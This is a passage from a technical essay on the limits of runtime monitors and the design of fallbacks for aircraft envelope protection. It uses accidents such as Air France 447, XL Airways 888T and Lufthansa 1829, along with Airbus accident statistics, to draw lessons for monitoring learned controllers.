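Randomizing the alarm does not help. A monitor that raises the alarm with probability *q* whenever it receives *r* has a false alarm rate of *q* in the normal condition and a miss rate of 1 − *q* in the novel one, so the two always add up to 1. A bigger network or more training data does not help either, because the resulting rule still depends only on *r*. Looking at the learned controller's internal signals or comparing several copies of it also adds nothing, since the computer calculates all of these from *r*.

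Real readings are noisy, so the two conditions usually overlap without being identical. If the probability distributions of their readings share 30% of their area, then for any monitor

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 0.30

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The TaxiNet detector used a low threshold, which caught more failures but raised more false alarms.

If the readings cannot separate the two conditions, the designer has to judge which is more likely. Suppose the novel condition is present in one in a million of the cases where *r* appears. Raising the alarm is then worthwhile only if a miss does about a million times as much harm as a false alarm. Engineers can estimate such odds for a known fault like pitot icing, but not for a condition that nobody has met.

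### The frozen vanes again

While XL Airways 888T cruised at 32,000 feet, its two frozen vanes read about 4 degrees, which was also the true angle of attack. A healthy aircraft in smooth air would have produced nearly the same readings, so a monitor that used only the three vanes could not have detected the fault. The undetected fault did no harm until the aircraft slowed down.

Once the aircraft slowed, the vanes disagreed. In the earlier example of 4, 4 and 13 degrees, either vanes 1 and 2 have frozen and vane 3 is right, or vane 3 has failed and the others are right. The readings are the same in both cases. Voting assumes that one failure is more likely than two. With the illustrative rates used earlier, a fault in vane 3 alone happens on one flight in 10,000 and a shared blockage on one in 100,000, so the vote would be right about ten times out of eleven. That makes voting reasonable,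 but it can still be wrong, as it was on Lufthansa 1829.

The limit holds only for a fixed set of readings, so a designer can escape it by getting different ones.

#### Another physical channel

A check against pitch angle would have exposed both the frozen vanes at Perpignan and the Superjet's false angle-of-attack readings. Just before its dive, the Superjet was flying nearly level with its nose 5 to 6 degrees up, while its angle-of-attack sensors read 10 degrees or more. A check with a margin of 3 degrees would have caught the error.

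The wind that the computers calculate from airspeed and ground speed can serve as a similar check on the pitot probes. In the BEA's icing example, the calculated wind shifts by 279 knots, and real wind doesn't change that much in a few seconds. The shift would appear even if all three probes iced up identically and the vote among them detected no fault.

The extra channel has to survive the event that corrupts the first, which wheel sensors may not do in rain.

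#### Motion over time

The A330 rejects airspeed when the voted value falls by more than 30 knots in one second. At 35,000 feet, 30 knots on the display is about 50 knots of true airspeed, and losing that much in a second would take a deceleration of about 2.7 g. An airliner that lost all its thrust in cruise would decelerate at less than a tenth of a g, so either the reading must be false or the wind must have changed violently. This check works even when the three measured speeds agree. But if ice lowered all three readings together by 5 knots a second, the indicated speed could fall by 100 knots without triggering the check.

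Frozen vanes produce the opposite sign, a reading that changes too little. This sign is harder to use because a constant reading is normal in smooth air.

#### A probing manoeuvre

An aircraft can also reveal a frozen angle-of-attack vane by maneuvering. A gentle pull to 1.1 g needs 10% more lift. At the cruise figures used for the A330, this raises the lift coefficient from 0.52 to about 0.57, which takes roughly half a degree more angle of attack. On approach, where one degree corresponds to only about 5 knots, the same pull takes about 1.3 degrees. A frozen vane would show no change, while the accelerometers would register the pull. Half a degree is close to the effect of ordinary turbulence, so the test would work better at low speed or if the aircraft repeated it.

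Probing has risks. The XL Airways crew were in effect probing when they slowed down to see whether the protection would act, and they had no limit at which to stop. A pull of a tenth of a g at a safe speed reveals the same fault with little danger. Miki and colleagues follow the same principle when they suggest that a robot touch doubtful ground with one foot before stepping on it.

#### A response that suits both explanations

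A system that cannot tell two conditions apart may still be able to act safely in both. Flying by pitch and thrust works this way, and so does Airbus's emergency procedure for frozen vanes, because the crew can switch off any two air data units. But the system then gives up something in the normal condition, in these cases automatic speed control or stall protection.

### Where the precedent is weak

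Engineers can write an airliner's equations of motion, calculate roughly where it stalls, and describe its flight with a handful of variables. An angle-of-attack vane delivers one number, which can stick, jump, drift or spike, and engineers can test each of these failures. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and nobody can list the ways it can mislead a network. This makes a learned controller harder to monitor than normal law. But even with only one number per vane to consider, Airbus overlooked repeated spikes on the A330.

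A more basic difference is that a learned controller can go wrong even when its inputs are correct, which normal law rarely does. TaxiNet followed the wrong painted marking although its camera was working. The accidents in the table mostly involve false sensor data, so they leave out a kind of failure that designers of learned controllers must also handle.

Certification is another difference, though a smaller one than it seems. Regulators write extra requirements for aircraft with envelope protection. The FAA (2024) did so for an aircraft with stall protection and automatic thrust, stating that its ordinary rules lacked adequate safety standards for that feature. The Brazilian regulator ANAC's *Special Condition for Flight Envelope Protection of High Angle of Attack* defines the protection as a function that the pilot cannot override, and requires the manufacturer to show that its loss is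 improbable and that it still works when ice lowers the stalling angle. A developer of a neural network controller would struggle to meet these requirements. But a calculated probability of failure covers only the causes that someone has listed, as Qantas 72 showed.

Aircraft also carry two trained pilots, whereas a delivery robot or an unmanned wingman has nobody on board. This can be an advantage, because designers who cannot rely on a person to sort out a confused handover have to build and test an automatic one. They can also rehearse the handover in training. The Air France pilots had each practised unreliable airspeed once on an A330 simulator, while 40% of the ANYmal controller's training runs used corrupted maps. Unlike an aircraft in cruise, many ground vehicles can stop.

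### Where the precedent is strong

Shared inputs appear in both fields because good sensors are expensive and designers reuse them. Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as completely independent of the primary controller. In the planned Have Leash flight test, its software would be independent, but both systems would read the same report of the aircraft's state. TaxiNet and its detector also share a camera.

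Handovers are rare in a good system, which makes them hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback fails in fewer than 1% of handovers, engineers need about 300 handovers without a failure. If a handover happens once in 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours of operation. A new learned controller will have far fewer hours than that, so its developers will have to create handovers artificially, and these tend to be cleaner than real ones. For example, Hobbs and colleagues allow early flights in which a simulator on the ground replaces the lead aircraft and sends signals to the wingman. This is a sensible way to avoid a collision, but it tests the filter without the real sensors' faults.

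Fallbacks also seem more effective than they are when nobody has to rely on them fully, as the unreliable airspeed procedure did before Air France 447. If a learned controller's operators often caught problems before the monitor triggered, its developers would overestimate the fallback in the same way.

The aviation precedent is therefore good evidence about how to arrange the monitor, inputs and fallback, but much weaker evidence about how well a monitor can recognise that a network has gone wrong. The lessons about shared sensors and handovers apply to learned controllers almost unchanged, but numbers such as thresholds and failure rates do not carry over.

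### What the accident rates show

Accident reports describe the flights on which the arrangement failed, and a reader who saw only those might conclude that envelope protection does more harm than good. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) suggests otherwise. It divides jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computerised navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. These are the averages over ten years, per million flights:

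| Generation | Fatal loss-of-control accidents | All fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (for example the Boeing 727) | 0.34 | 1.11 |
| 3 (for example the 737, including the MAX) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 (for example the A320, A330, 777 and 787) | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The figures for generation 2 are older, because Airbus plots a generation only for years in which it makes more than a million flights. Over the whole period since 1958, generation 4's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than generation 3's.

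Airbus compiled these figures and has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. The count leaves out ferry, test and acceptance flights, which excludes both XL Airways 888T and the Superjet. Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 count towards the 91%, but they happened too long ago to affect the ten-year average. The two MAX crashes fall in generation 3, but the 0.06 may not include them because Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes accidents due primarily to a system failure.

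None of this overturns the comparison. Generation 4 had made 293 million flights by the end of 2025, and adding the two excluded crashes would raise its lifetime rate by only about 0.007 per million. If generation 3 made about 150 million flights in the last decade, its rate of 0.06 means about nine accidents, and removing both MAX crashes would lower the rate to a little under 0.05. Generation 4's ten-year rate of zero is uncertain, because having no accidents in a similar number of flights is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.02 per million.

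A harder problem is that the two generations differ in more than envelope protection. Generation 4 aircraft are newer on average, and different airlines fly them on different routes. Their rate of fatal runway excursions is also 60% lower, which Airbus credits to better management of the aircraft's energy. If that entire 60% came instead from newer aircraft and better-run airlines, and the same advantage applied to loss of control, envelope protection and the rest of the fly-by-wire system would still account for a reduction of about 77% in the loss-of-control rate. Generation 4's loss-of-control rate is 9% of generation 3's, and dividing by 0.40 to remove that advantage gives about 23%.

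AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that IATA, the airlines' trade association, recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025. This independent count supports the same conclusion, but one year without such an accident is weak evidence because there are few in any year.

Envelope protection has almost certainly prevented many more deaths than its false actions have caused. Most of that benefit comes from flights on which the sensors worked, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the reversions work. Learned controllers have no comparable record. To show at 95% confidence that a controller's rate of fatal accidents is below 0.06 per million flights, an operator would need 50 million flights without a fatal accident.

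### Questions for a fallback proposal

1. Which single event could corrupt the inputs of the controller, the monitor and the fallback together? Air France 447 had three certified probes and one cloud. A useful answer lists the sensors that each component reads, and then goes through rain, ice, dirt, washing, power loss and maintenance errors for each pair. The Superjet shows that the last of these can affect both sides of an aircraft at once.

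2. If the monitor rejects the wrong sensor, how does anyone find out? On Lufthansa 1829 even the technicians on the ground first suspected the one vane that worked. A proposal should include at least one comparison with a different kind of measurement.

3. Can someone switch off the protection itself, and how long does that take? The Lufthansa crew needed nearly an hour, and the Superjet crew had only a few minutes. An operator should have a control that does this directly, without having to make the computers believe that more sensors have failed.

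4. What ends the reversion? The Jetstar 787 did not regain its protections in flight, while the flight directors on Air France 447 came back unasked. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched designs, which keep control until stated criteria are met, from designs that switch back and forth frequently. A proposal should state those criteria, and tell the operator when control returns. Ending a protection matters as well as restoring one. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Embraer S.A. Airplanes* (2024) followed a hard landing in which a business jet's angle-of-attack limiter engaged in unstable air on final approach and stayed engaged until touchdown.

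5. Does the alarm name the cause? The Air France crew saw a list of lost functions, while the 787's crew saw "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE". For a learned controller, "camera unreliable" is more useful than "autonomy disengaged".

6. Has anyone used the fallback in the condition that triggers it? The Air France crew's simulator exercises did not reproduce a failure in cruise. A test of a taxiing aircraft's emergency braking should take place on a wet runway if rain is what blinds the camera.

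7. What happens if nobody does anything for a minute? Air France 447 would have kept nearly the same height until its speed readings recovered. With a false activation at low altitude, as on the Superjet, a minute of inaction would probably have been fatal. A fallback that is safe without any action gives a surprised operator time to think, and one that is not needs to act by itself, using sensors that the triggering event has left intact.
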